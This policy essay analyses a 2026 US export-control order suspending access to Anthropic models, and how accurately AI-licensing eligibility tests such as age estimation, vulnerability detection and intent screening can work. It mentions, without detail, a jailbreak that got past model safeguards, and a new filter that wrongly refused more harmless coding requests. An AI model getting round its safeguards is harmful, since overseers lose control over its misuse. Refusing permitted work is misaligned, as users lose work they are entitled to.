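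Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, all already known. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. These tests are good evidence that the reported results were not dangerous in themselves. They don't show whether the technique could have done more against other targets, and the government published no evidence that it could.

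### The disputed legal basis

The Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use goods and technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. It can publish a rule for a whole category of product or send one company a confidential "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world rather than particular customers.

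Lutnick cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and an export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about those services, but finds no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide requirement.

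The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a Chinese engineer there, the law treats the release as an export to China. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons under the rule.

The rule applies to ordinary customers only if answering their prompts counts as releasing the model's technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that a stretch, because customers never see the source code or the weights (the model's parameters). The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. It had also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the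 controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Commerce has two possible replies. One relies on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access resembles transferring the technology. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

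The other reply is that some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include some instructions for cyberattacks. This would justify controls on those particular outputs, but to justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block them. The legal argument therefore depends partly on the disputed jailbreak.

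The deemed-export rule fits Anthropic's foreign employees, at least those who handle the weights, much better than it fits customers. The case against the order looks stronger for customers, but no court has ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued in June and dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

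### A restricted group with no test

The order let US persons use the models, but Anthropic could not identify them, so it served nobody. Checking passports would not have been enough, because a Canadian with US permanent residence could lawfully use the models but a Canadian on a temporary work visa could not.

A fairly accurate check might not have allowed the service to continue either. If a model had 100 million users, half of them foreign persons, a test that correctly identified 99 per cent of the foreign persons would still admit 500,000 people whom it was illegal to supply. The letter set no acceptable error rate, so Anthropic's only safe course was to stop the service.

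The FDA usually avoids this problem by holding back a drug until its essential test is ready. It makes an exception for urgent safety warnings on drugs already on sale. That is closer to Fable's situation, but doctors can still prescribe those drugs and judge for themselves who is at risk, while Anthropic had no such discretion. Commerce could have allowed time to build a check, but if the danger was as grave as officials believed, it would have continued during the delay.

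### Nationality as a marker

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Almost everyone who works for those services is a foreign person, so a nationality test would have very high sensitivity if users were honest about who they were.

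Treated as a test for hostile users, the order would have a tiny positive predictive value. Roughly 8 billion people are foreign persons under US export rules. Even if 100,000 of them, a purely illustrative figure, would have used the models for a hostile intelligence service, the order would have excluded about 80,000 people for each one it was aimed at. By comparison, the abacavir test excludes about two patients from the drug for each one it protects.

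The jailbreak that prompted the order would work equally well for an American criminal. Foreign misuse is arguably harder to deter, because US authorities can arrest the American but seldom someone in Moscow. That supports restricting people in particular countries more than a ban that includes Canadians and Germans, and the intelligence provision that Lutnick cited already applies to a list of countries. Commerce probably used nationality because export law gave it power over foreigners, not because it had evidence that nationality best predicted misuse.

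A user's connections may matter more than citizenship. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that US officials had worried that a Mythos partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China. A nationality test would have treated the company like any other firm from an allied country.

The order also excluded people whose work could have reduced the danger. Rozenshtein warned that it might bar some of the Anthropic researchers needed to fix the safeguards. It applied to foreign staff at other US companies and to security teams in allied countries. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost that access within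 days. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, cited the episode as a reason not to rely too heavily on particular models.

Because Anthropic shut down the models completely, American defenders lost them too. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised the letter and said the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". Nobody appears to have measured how many flaws went unfixed as a result. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, which must have limited the loss.

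### The list of trusted partners

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees". Anthropic's foreign employees regained access too. Semafor reported that the letter covered more than 100 institutions, including major companies and government agencies, and Chatham House noted that all of them were American. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

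The list solved the identification problem. For users at listed organisations, Commerce in effect stopped using personal nationality as a marker and relied on their employer instead. Officials had to consider each organisation only once. Anthropic then had to confirm only that an account belonged to a listed organisation, which already knew who worked there. A French engineer at a listed American company could now use Mythos 5, but one at an unlisted French company could not.

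This arrangement suits a model meant for a few hundred organisations but would be very slow for a larger population. If officials can approve 100 organisations every two weeks, approving 10,000 would take nearly four years. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The first 100 organisations may also have been the easiest to approve, since Anthropic had already vetted its Glasswing partners.

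A list also doesn't show whether a user whom officials have not considered would qualify. A laboratory can run a HER2 test on a patient unknown to the FDA because the criterion is public and anyone with the right equipment can apply it. A hospital missing from Annex A had no published criterion to meet. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place, but his letter, as reported, included no explanation of how officials chose the organisations. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

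Unpublished criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives access to its own party's national committee before an election but not to the other party's. A public test would not prevent all such abuse, but a refused applicant could at least show that it had met the published criterion.

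For Fable 5, the mass-market product, Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks every user's requests and the model's answers. Anthropic reported that it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also flagged more harmless coding requests than before, which meant extra refusals for users generally. Anthropic added that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day, without a list of approved users or a nationality test.

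Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations for the time being. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to new models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to notify them promptly of serious jailbreaks.

### US policy on model access since June

OpenAI began a staged release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June that restricted access in much the same way, but at the government's request and without a formal order. The administration approved a broad launch in early July. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) sees these events as part of a wider shift from controlling models and hardware to controlling who may use a model and for what.

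The administration has a general framework for such decisions but has not published it. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy) explains that an executive order of 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing and told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The order also called for a framework under which developers could volunteer unreleased models for review. The White House said it had finished the framework on 1 August. A month later, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework's contents, the companies taking part and its legal authority (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) reported that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing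 them with foreign governments.

Commerce has since published a rule on remote access to computing power rather than models. It took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to certain companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies if a customer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This test is much narrower than foreign nationality, and a data centre can often check it in company records, although shell companies can hide the real owner. The rule also avoids the dispute over whether using a model is an export, because the licence requirement applies to the chips.

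## What an eligibility test can measure

A data-centre operator can usually find out where a customer's parent company has its headquarters. An AI licence might depend on traits that are harder to establish, such as a person's age, job or intentions, and only some of these can be checked against a reliable record. Whether a test could support a licence also depends on how rare dangerous applicants are and how much damage each could do.

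### Three kinds of validity

Medical researchers judge a test in three ways. Analytical validity is how accurately the test measures its target, such as the amount of HER2 in a tumour. Clinical validity is how well the target predicts the outcome that matters, such as a response to trastuzumab. Clinical utility is whether patients do better when doctors use the test.

A test can detect a marker reliably and still be poor at predicting who will be harmed. Laboratories can identify the gene variant behind abacavir reactions very reliably, but only about half of its carriers react. Screening is still useful because doctors can offer other HIV drugs to the people it excludes. If there were no other drug, the same test might do carriers more harm than good.

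To establish analytical validity, researchers need a reference standard, the best available way of finding out who has the trait. They give the test to people whose status they know from it and count the mistakes. The reference standard for age is a birth record, but nothing comparable exists for some of the traits that matter most to an AI licence.

### Identity and professional role

Identity is the easiest trait to check. A verifier can compare a passport with the issuing government's records and the applicant's face with the photograph. Researchers can measure the error rate by submitting genuine and forged documents and counting how many of each the verifier accepts.

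Identity checks are weakest on clinical validity, because knowing someone's name barely helps predict what they will do with an AI system. The checks are useful mainly after misuse, when a company can keep a banned user from returning under a new email address and the police can find someone who has committed a crime. Both probably deter some misuse, but the accuracy of the passport check doesn't show how much.

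Professional role is harder to define. Doctors and lawyers appear on public registers, but in most countries security researchers and most biologists do not. Someone has to decide whether a student who reports software flaws for prize money counts as a security professional. Two careful verifiers could disagree without either making a factual mistake, so part of any measured error rate would depend on which definition the researchers used.

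A person's job also predicts both their legitimate need for a model and their ability to misuse it. People who defend networks for a living have more legitimate uses for a cyber model than others do, and probably less wish to misuse it, but they are better at attacking networks. The same is true in biology, where Anthropic found scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development.

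A company could measure the utility of a role check for a modestly risky capability as the abacavir investigators did, by randomly assigning applicants to a full check or a quick one. The trial would need very many applicants because misuse is so rare, and it would not be acceptable for a model that can break into company networks unaided.

### Age

The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* distinguishes three ways to check age. Verification relies on documents, estimation uses physical features or movements, and inference uses existing information about the user. Two large public evaluations have measured how well software estimates age from a face.

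The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement laboratory, tests software that estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes tests on about 11 million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. On one set of visa photographs, the best algorithm's average error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years a decade later. However, an average error does not show how many children the software takes for adults, so NIST also measures what happens under a "Challenge 25" policy. A shop or website with this policy accepts anyone who appears to be at least 25 and asks everyone else for further proof, which leaves a seven-year margin for error above the age limit of 18.

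The August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms. The table gives results on immigration-office photographs for the algorithms with the lowest, median and highest error rates for 17-year-olds under Challenge 25. It also shows the effect of raising the cut-off to 28.

| Algorithm | 17-year-olds accepted, cut-off 25 | 17-year-olds accepted, cut-off 28 | Adults sent for a second check, cut-off 25 | Adults sent for a second check, cut-off 28 |
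|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (lowest) | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Ondato (median) | 7.8% | 1.8% | 10.3% | 17.7% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu (highest) | 52.2% | 26.3% | 4.8% | 10.7% |

A higher cut-off protects more children and delays more adults. The figures for adults give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, and most of the adults delayed are younger than the cut-off. A service whose customers are mostly in their early twenties would therefore have to send a far larger share of them for a second check than the table shows.

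Error rates depend heavily on age. One algorithm accepted 2 per cent of 14-year-olds under Challenge 25 but 10 per cent of 17-year-olds. Poorer photographs also led to more errors. Even good algorithms' error rates vary by sex and region of birth. Regula's accepted 7 per cent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, compared with 1.3 per cent of those born in East Asia and 0.2 per cent of boys born there. A single published error rate can hide differences this large. NIST did not test disguises or cosmetics, so its figures describe people who are not trying to cheat.

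Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that by May 2026 the lowest Challenge 25 error rate was 1.7 per cent. The article doesn't give the ages this covers, so it's hard to tell how much the technology has improved since 2025.

Australia's trial examined harder cases. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British firm that certifies age checks, ran the trial with Australian government funding. The firm's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) reports around 28,000 facial tests, mostly on school students, at age limits of 13 and 16. Its tables show the share of people of each age that the software accepted.

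| True age | Accepted at the 13+ limit | Accepted at the 16+ limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 62.9% | 25.2% (everyone under 13) |
| 13 | 76.4% | 38.3% |
| 14 | 89.7% | 59.4% |
| 15 | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| 16 | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| 17 | 98.7% | 91.3% |

The software accepted almost three-quarters of 15-year-olds at a limit meant to exclude them and turned away about one 16-year-old in seven. These results look much worse than NIST's mainly because the cut-off was the age limit itself, with no margin for error. Estimates that are wrong by two or three years on average cannot separate 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds. The trial's evaluators agree, calling it "a fundamental misunderstanding" to expect age estimation to enforce an exact limit without a margin.

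A margin is easier to use for an age limit of 18 than for one of 13, because an adult the software misjudges can usually show a driving licence, but many 14-year-olds have no official document. If a website with a limit of 13 accepted only people who looked at least 16, it would keep out more children under 13 but also refuse a large share of the 13- to 15-year-olds it should admit.

The Age Check Certification Scheme's conclusions are more favourable than its data. The text says that systems with a limit of 13 "reliably" reject children aged 11 and 12, but the table shows that they accepted 47 per cent of 11-year-olds and 63 per cent of 12-year-olds. The text also says that 8.5 per cent of 16-year-olds were refused at the 16+ limit, but the figure in the table is 13.9 per cent. The 16+ figures exclude two providers because they performed so badly. In *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final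 Report released*, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia said the final report had vindicated its earlier criticism that the trial's organisers made technology-friendly claims, some of which their own evidence contradicted. The group's chair had resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025.

OpenAI uses age checks at a much larger scale. In January, it announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that ChatGPT would predict whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. Since August, the company has moved every minor it detects into ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and does not imply that the chatbot has feelings, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Adults mistaken for teenagers can prove their age through the identity firm Persona, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

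The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had mistaken minors for adults in about 12 per cent of cases. The Decoder, which relayed the report, put ChatGPT's weekly users under 18 at about 100 million. If the rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors would get the adult version. Keegan reports in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* that staff had warned the system's mistakes would let minors into a planned "adult mode" with erotic content, and OpenAI postponed the launch.

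The system also mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck with the teenage restrictions. The 12 per cent figure is hard to judge without knowing how many adults the system wrongly restricts, because OpenAI could catch nearly every minor by restricting enough adults.

All these figures concern analytical validity. Age is only a rough guide to who needs protection, since a person does not become much less vulnerable on their eighteenth birthday. Correct identification also helps only if the protections that follow it work. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests of those protections by the advocacy group Common Sense Media. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent's, discussed self-harm with ChatGPT for 15 minutes without triggering the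 promised alert to the parent. Conversations of 30 minutes and an hour did not trigger one either. These were a few staged conversations, so they cannot give a failure rate, but they show that a system can have a user's correct age and still fail to protect them.

### Psychological vulnerability

The missing alerts concern a trait that is harder to measure than age. The best-known figures on this trait come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted two of the rates into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

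| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | Not converted |

OpenAI first wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem and reviewed them with outside mental health experts. It then estimated how often those signs appeared in real conversations. Some users showed signs of more than one problem, so the rows overlap. The company calls the figures initial estimates that may change materially.

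The figures count signs in text, not diagnoses. Someone writing a novel about suicide, or worrying about a friend, might produce some of the same signs, and a person in serious trouble might never mention it to a chatbot. As OpenAI acknowledges, the counts are also very sensitive to the accuracy of the detection system. Suppose that 0.07 per cent of users are in crisis and the system detects 90 per cent of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the other users (a specificity of 99.99 per cent), it flags about 0.073 per cent of all users, which is close to the true share. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 (a specificity of 99.9 per cent), it flags about 0.163 per cent, more than twice the true share, and most of the people flagged are not in crisis.

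Researchers can correct for this if they know how accurate the system is:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

where the false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. To find the sensitivity and specificity, they would need a reference standard. For several psychiatric conditions a reasonable one exists, a structured interview with a clinician. OpenAI or an outside team could invite a sample of flagged and unflagged users to be interviewed, then compare the results with the system's.

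Clinicians would not always agree about a stranger's state of mind after reading a few pages of text. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether particular ChatGPT responses were desirable, they agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Judgements about users' conditions would probably vary at least as much.

An interview would also leave clinical validity unsettled. A diagnosis of mania does not establish that a chatbot will make the person worse, and the four-week loneliness trial did not answer the same question for emotional attachment.

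### Intent

No interview or laboratory test can establish whether an applicant means to misuse an AI system. Applicants who intend misuse have good reason to hide it, and others may form the intention later. Researchers therefore cannot measure a test's error rate by running it on people whose intentions they know. They can use substitutes, but none measures quite the same thing.

The hired impostors proposed for the cyber licence can show how well a verifier spots forged papers, but not how well it detects harmful intent, because the impostors intend no harm. A verifier would find no forgery if a real attacker had genuine papers and a genuine job.

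Later behaviour is closer to what the test is meant to measure, but a company sees it only in the people it admits. Suppose a company admits 9,000 of 10,000 applicants and catches three of them misusing the model within a year. It knows that it should have refused at least 1 in 3,000 of the people it admitted. It doesn't know how many of the 1,000 people it refused would have misused the model, so it can't calculate the test's sensitivity or specificity. To find out, it would have to admit a random sample of the people it considers dangerous.

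Experienced investigators' ratings of each application could serve as a third substitute. But if the investigators tended to suspect applicants from certain countries, a test that agreed with them nearly every time would reproduce that bias and still score well.

For these reasons, any stated error rate for a test of intent would describe something else, such as how often the test misses forged documents. Regulators would do better to test for authorisation wherever they can, because a network's owner can confirm it. Authorisation is less useful in biology, where dangerous research may have no target whose owner could object.

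### Two worked examples

The next calculation uses invented numbers. It assumes that someone has managed to build a very accurate test, with a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent. A positive result means that the test flags a person as having the trait that is grounds for refusal. A million people take the test. In the first case, the trait is being a minor, and a fifth of them have it, as might happen on a popular website. In the second, the trait is malicious intent, and 100 of them have it.

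| | 20% have the trait | 100 in a million are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| People with the trait | 200,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 190,000 | 95 |
| Missed and admitted | 10,000 | 5 |
| People without the trait | 800,000 | 999,900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 16,000 | 19,998 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 92% | 0.5% |

When the trait is common, about 92 per cent of the people flagged have it, but when it is rare, fewer than 1 in 200 do. In the rare case, the test flags about 20,000 people and still admits five malicious applicants. For half of the flags to be correct, the specificity would have to be about 99.99 per cent, which means wrongly flagging only 1 honest person in 10,000.

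Companion diagnostics mostly test for traits far more common than malice, such as HER2 or the gene variant that roughly 1 in 20 patients in the abacavir trial carried. A regulator who required the same sensitivity and specificity of an AI eligibility test would therefore get far worse results.

### When testing beats open access

A test that is wrong about almost everyone it flags may still be worth using, if each malicious person it stops would have done enough damage. Let p be the share of applicants who are malicious, s the test's sensitivity and c its specificity. B is the benefit from admitting one honest applicant, and T is the cost of testing one person, including the time it takes them and the privacy they give up. H is the harm to expect from admitting one malicious applicant, beyond what that person would do anyway if refused. The average value per applicant is then:

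open access = (1 − p)B − pH

access with a test = (1 − p)cB − p(1 − s)H − T

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that testing is better when:

p × s × H > (1 − p) × (1 − c) × B + T

The left side is the harm the test prevents. The right side is the benefit lost when the test wrongly refuses honest people, plus the cost of testing everyone.

Take the million applicants with 100 malicious ones among them, and suppose that access is worth $1,000 to each honest user and that each test costs $50. Testing beats open access if a malicious user would do more than about $737,000 of harm. There is also an upper limit, because a government could refuse everyone instead. Testing beats a complete refusal when:

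(1 − p) × c × B > p × (1 − s) × H + T

With the same numbers, this holds as long as each malicious user causes less than about $186 million in harm. Above that, the harm from the five who get through exceeds the honest users' combined benefits.

| Expected harm per malicious user admitted | Open access | Test | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | +$990 million | +$929 million | 0 |
| $10 million | About 0 | +$880 million | 0 |
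| $1 billion | −$99 billion | −$4.1 billion | 0 |

In the first row, the test is a waste of money, and in the second, it is clearly the best choice. In the third, it prevents $95 billion of harm compared with open access, but refusing everyone is still better.

An expected harm of $1 billion per malicious user could mean that each one has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. If five such users pass the test, the chance of at least one disaster is about 5 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵). The other 95 per cent of the time, no disaster happens and the test looks successful, so a few years without a disaster would be poor evidence that the test was good enough.

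In that case, testing would be worthwhile only if the test's sensitivity rose to about 99.1 per cent. Rejecting about 320 hired impostors in a row would be good evidence of this, but the result might not hold for a foreign intelligence service, which can give its staff real jobs at real companies. Governments might also refuse to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against ordinary benefits, and instead set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

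A company knows what its test costs and can estimate the benefits reasonably well, but the formula also requires p and s for malicious intent, which are largely unknown. If only 10 of the million applicants were malicious instead of 100, the harm needed to justify testing would rise tenfold, to about $7.4 million per malicious applicant. Writing the numbers down would still help, because a regulator would have to state how much harm it expected and critics could dispute the figure.

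### One safeguard among several

Supporters of access tests can reply that the decision need not rest on a single test. A flag could lead to further checks rather than refusal, just as laboratories follow an ambiguous HER2 stain with hybridisation. The Age Assurance Technology Trial examined this approach for age checks in a separate volume and found that combining checks can reduce error rates.

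Suppose the 20,093 people flagged among the million applicants take a second test, as accurate as the first and independent of it, and the company refuses only those who fail both. The number of honest people refused falls from about 20,000 to 400, but the number of malicious people admitted rises from about 5 to 10, because each now has two chances to pass. If the company instead tested everyone twice and refused anyone who failed either test, it would probably admit no malicious applicants but would refuse almost 40,000 honest ones. A second test lets a company reduce one kind of mistake with a much smaller increase in the other than if it moved a single cut-off, provided that the tests fail for different reasons. Checking the same forged letter twice, for example, would hardly help.

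The response to a flag can also be milder than refusal. OpenAI sends some sensitive conversations to safer models and points users to crisis helplines. Even if most people who see a helpline number are not in crisis, they lose very little by seeing it. In the formula, B is then the small loss from an unnecessary intervention rather than the whole value of access, so a fairly inaccurate test can be worth using for this purpose even though it would be a terrible basis for denying access.

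Safeguards that apply to every user, such as filters on dangerous requests, reduce H, the harm per malicious user. If they stop 90 per cent of that harm, $1 billion drops to $100 million, which is below the $186 million limit, so a test that was too weak on its own becomes good enough. For smaller dangers, the same filters can make the test unnecessary, since a harm of $5 million drops to $500,000, which is below the $737,000 needed to justify testing. The reply is therefore strongest for the most dangerous systems, as long as the filters do not also block much of the honest users' work.

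It also assumes that the filters work as well against the five malicious users who passed the test as against the other 95. Someone skilled enough to deceive a verifier may well be better than average at evading filters, in which case the harm would fall by less than 90 per cent.

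## Users who choose or fake their group

How well an eligibility test works depends on who applies and how they prepare, and a licence gives people reasons to change both. Companion diagnostics do not have this problem. A tumour's HER2 level can change as the cancer progresses, but not because the FDA requires a test for trastuzumab. Without that requirement, the same 15 to 20 per cent of breast cancers would be HER2-positive. But if a security certificate unlocked a powerful cyber model, many more people would hold the certificate, or appear to.

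### Changing, lying and selecting

Some people would change honestly, for example by taking a course to qualify. Whether this weakens the test depends on why the trait was linked to safe use. If the course teaches people to avoid dangerous mistakes, the regulator should welcome more people taking it. If careful people merely happened to take it, those who now take it to qualify will not be as careful. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example that pupils do better at school when their parents own more books. If schools admitted pupils on that basis, parents could buy books that nobody read, and the number of books would no longer predict much even if parents reported it truthfully.

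Other people would claim a trait they lack or borrow the account of someone who has it. The evidence about genuine members of the group would still hold, but the people with access would now include impostors.

Selection can distort the results even if nobody changes or lies, because the people who apply may differ from those researchers studied. Suppose a country has a million security professionals, 100 of them malicious, and researchers correctly estimate from a random sample that the malicious share is 1 in 10,000. If 5 per cent of the honest professionals and half of the malicious ones apply for access, there will be about 50,000 honest applicants and 50 malicious ones, a malicious share of about 1 in 1,000, or ten times the researchers' estimate. Making the application more tedious could raise the share further, since honest people with only a mild interest would be the first to give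 up.

### When a qualification separates two groups

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied this problem in hiring, asking what an employer can learn from a qualification that anyone may obtain with money or effort. Spence distinguishes signals, such as education, which applicants can choose to change, from indices, such as age, which they cannot. HER2 status would also be an index.

In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 unit for the employer and another produces 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. Workers can buy education, which in this example does nothing for their productivity. An amount y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers only y/2, perhaps because they find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers do not bother to qualify if:

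1 > 2 − y\*

The more productive workers do qualify if:

2 − y\*/2 > 1

Both conditions hold when y\* is between 1 and 2. The employer then finds that educated workers are more productive, so it has no reason to change its policy. Spence calls this a signalling equilibrium. If education cost both groups the same, no value of y\* would satisfy both conditions and the employer would learn nothing from the qualification. Raising y\* within the range, say from 1.1 to 1.9, makes productive workers pay more for the qualification but gives the employer no extra information.

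A test for an AI licence separates the groups if eligible people find qualifying worth the effort and expense and ineligible people don't. In Spence's model, every worker who qualifies gains the same wage, so workers' incentives differ only in how hard qualifying is for them. Applicants for an AI model may value it very differently, and the most dangerous ones may value it most.

The figures below are invented. The cost to an ineligible applicant includes forged papers, a front company and the risk of getting caught. In the last column, the verifier's checks are so demanding that everyone's costs are 45 times higher.

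| Applicant | Value of access | Cost of qualifying | Net gain | Net gain with checks 45 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security researcher | $20,000 | $500 | +$19,500 | −$2,500 |
| Casual misuser | $300 | $5,000 | −$4,700 | −$224,700 |
| Well-funded attacker | $5,000,000 | $100,000 | +$4,900,000 | +$500,000 |

The ordinary checks work well against the casual misuser. They cost the attacker 200 times as much as the researcher, but the attacker still finds deception worthwhile. Stricter checks make matters worse, because the researcher gives up once costs have risen 40-fold, while the attacker gives up only after they have risen 50-fold. If costs rise in proportion for everyone, some level of strictness will separate two groups only when:

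value to eligible ÷ cost to eligible > value to ineligible ÷ cost to ineligible

The ratio is 40 for the researcher, 50 for the attacker and 0.06 for the casual misuser. A verifier should therefore look for checks that add much more to attackers' costs than to honest people's. One is to confirm permission with the network's owner, since a genuine tester can usually get an email from the client, while an attacker has to deceive the owner too. Another is punishment, since a 10 per cent chance of a loss the attacker valued at $50 million would add $5 million to its expected costs and nothing to the researcher's. A criminal gang within reach of the police might face such a risk, but a foreign intelligence service would not. The value to the attacker includes only what the licensed model adds to tools the attacker can get elsewhere, including models anyone can download.

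### Rules that anticipate the response

Spence's employer looks at one qualification, whereas a verifier may combine many pieces of evidence into a score. Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between two players. The Jury publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects people according to their features x. The Contestant sees the rule and can change x to y at a cost c(x, y). The model scores acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so a person who would be rejected will switch to features the rule accepts if the change costs less than 2. The Jury wants its decisions to match what each person was before any change. Strategic classification is the problem of finding a rule that does this as well as possible when everyone responds in their own interest.

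The main result of Hardt and colleagues covers costs that the Jury can write in this form:

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

Under this formula, the cost depends on how expensive the new features are and how much of that expense the old ones already cover. Moving from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For such costs, an efficient algorithm can learn a rule whose accuracy is as close to the best possible as the Jury wants. The rule is a single cut-off on how expensive a person's features are, set to allow for how people are expected to respond to it.

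For example, suppose that genuine professionals score at least 51 on a scale of evidence and that most people will buy up to 20 extra points to get in. A cut-off of 51 would admit everyone who started with at least 31, so the cut-off has to be 71 to exclude those who started below 51. Professionals who started with 51 to 70 points then have to buy points that provide no new information about them, and an attacker willing to buy as many as 60 points can still get in.

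If the costs do not have this form, finding a rule close to the best can be computationally intractable. Hardt and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard even for some natural costs, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) takes up related questions about less ambitious targets. This matters less for a licence, because a regulator choosing between a few rules could compare them all. A bigger problem is that nobody knows the attackers' costs. On review spam from the Brazilian social network Apontador, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when they had modelled the spammers' costs somewhat wrongly. But the misuse that most worries a licensing authority is rare, so it would supply far fewer examples than spam does.

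A gatekeeper might instead keep its rule secret, as OpenAI partly does by declining to explain the checks behind a refusal. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy fragile because the rule can leak and outsiders can often infer it from who gets in, but they accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary.

### Updating the rule each year

A regulator could also observe how people respond and adjust. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change what they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If θ stands for the rule in use and D(θ) for the population that results from using it, the rule's performative risk is its average error on that population:

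performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on people drawn from D(θ)

A rule is performatively optimal if no other rule has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best rule for the population it has produced, so retraining on new data would leave it unchanged. A stable rule may not be optimal, because another rule might have produced a better population.

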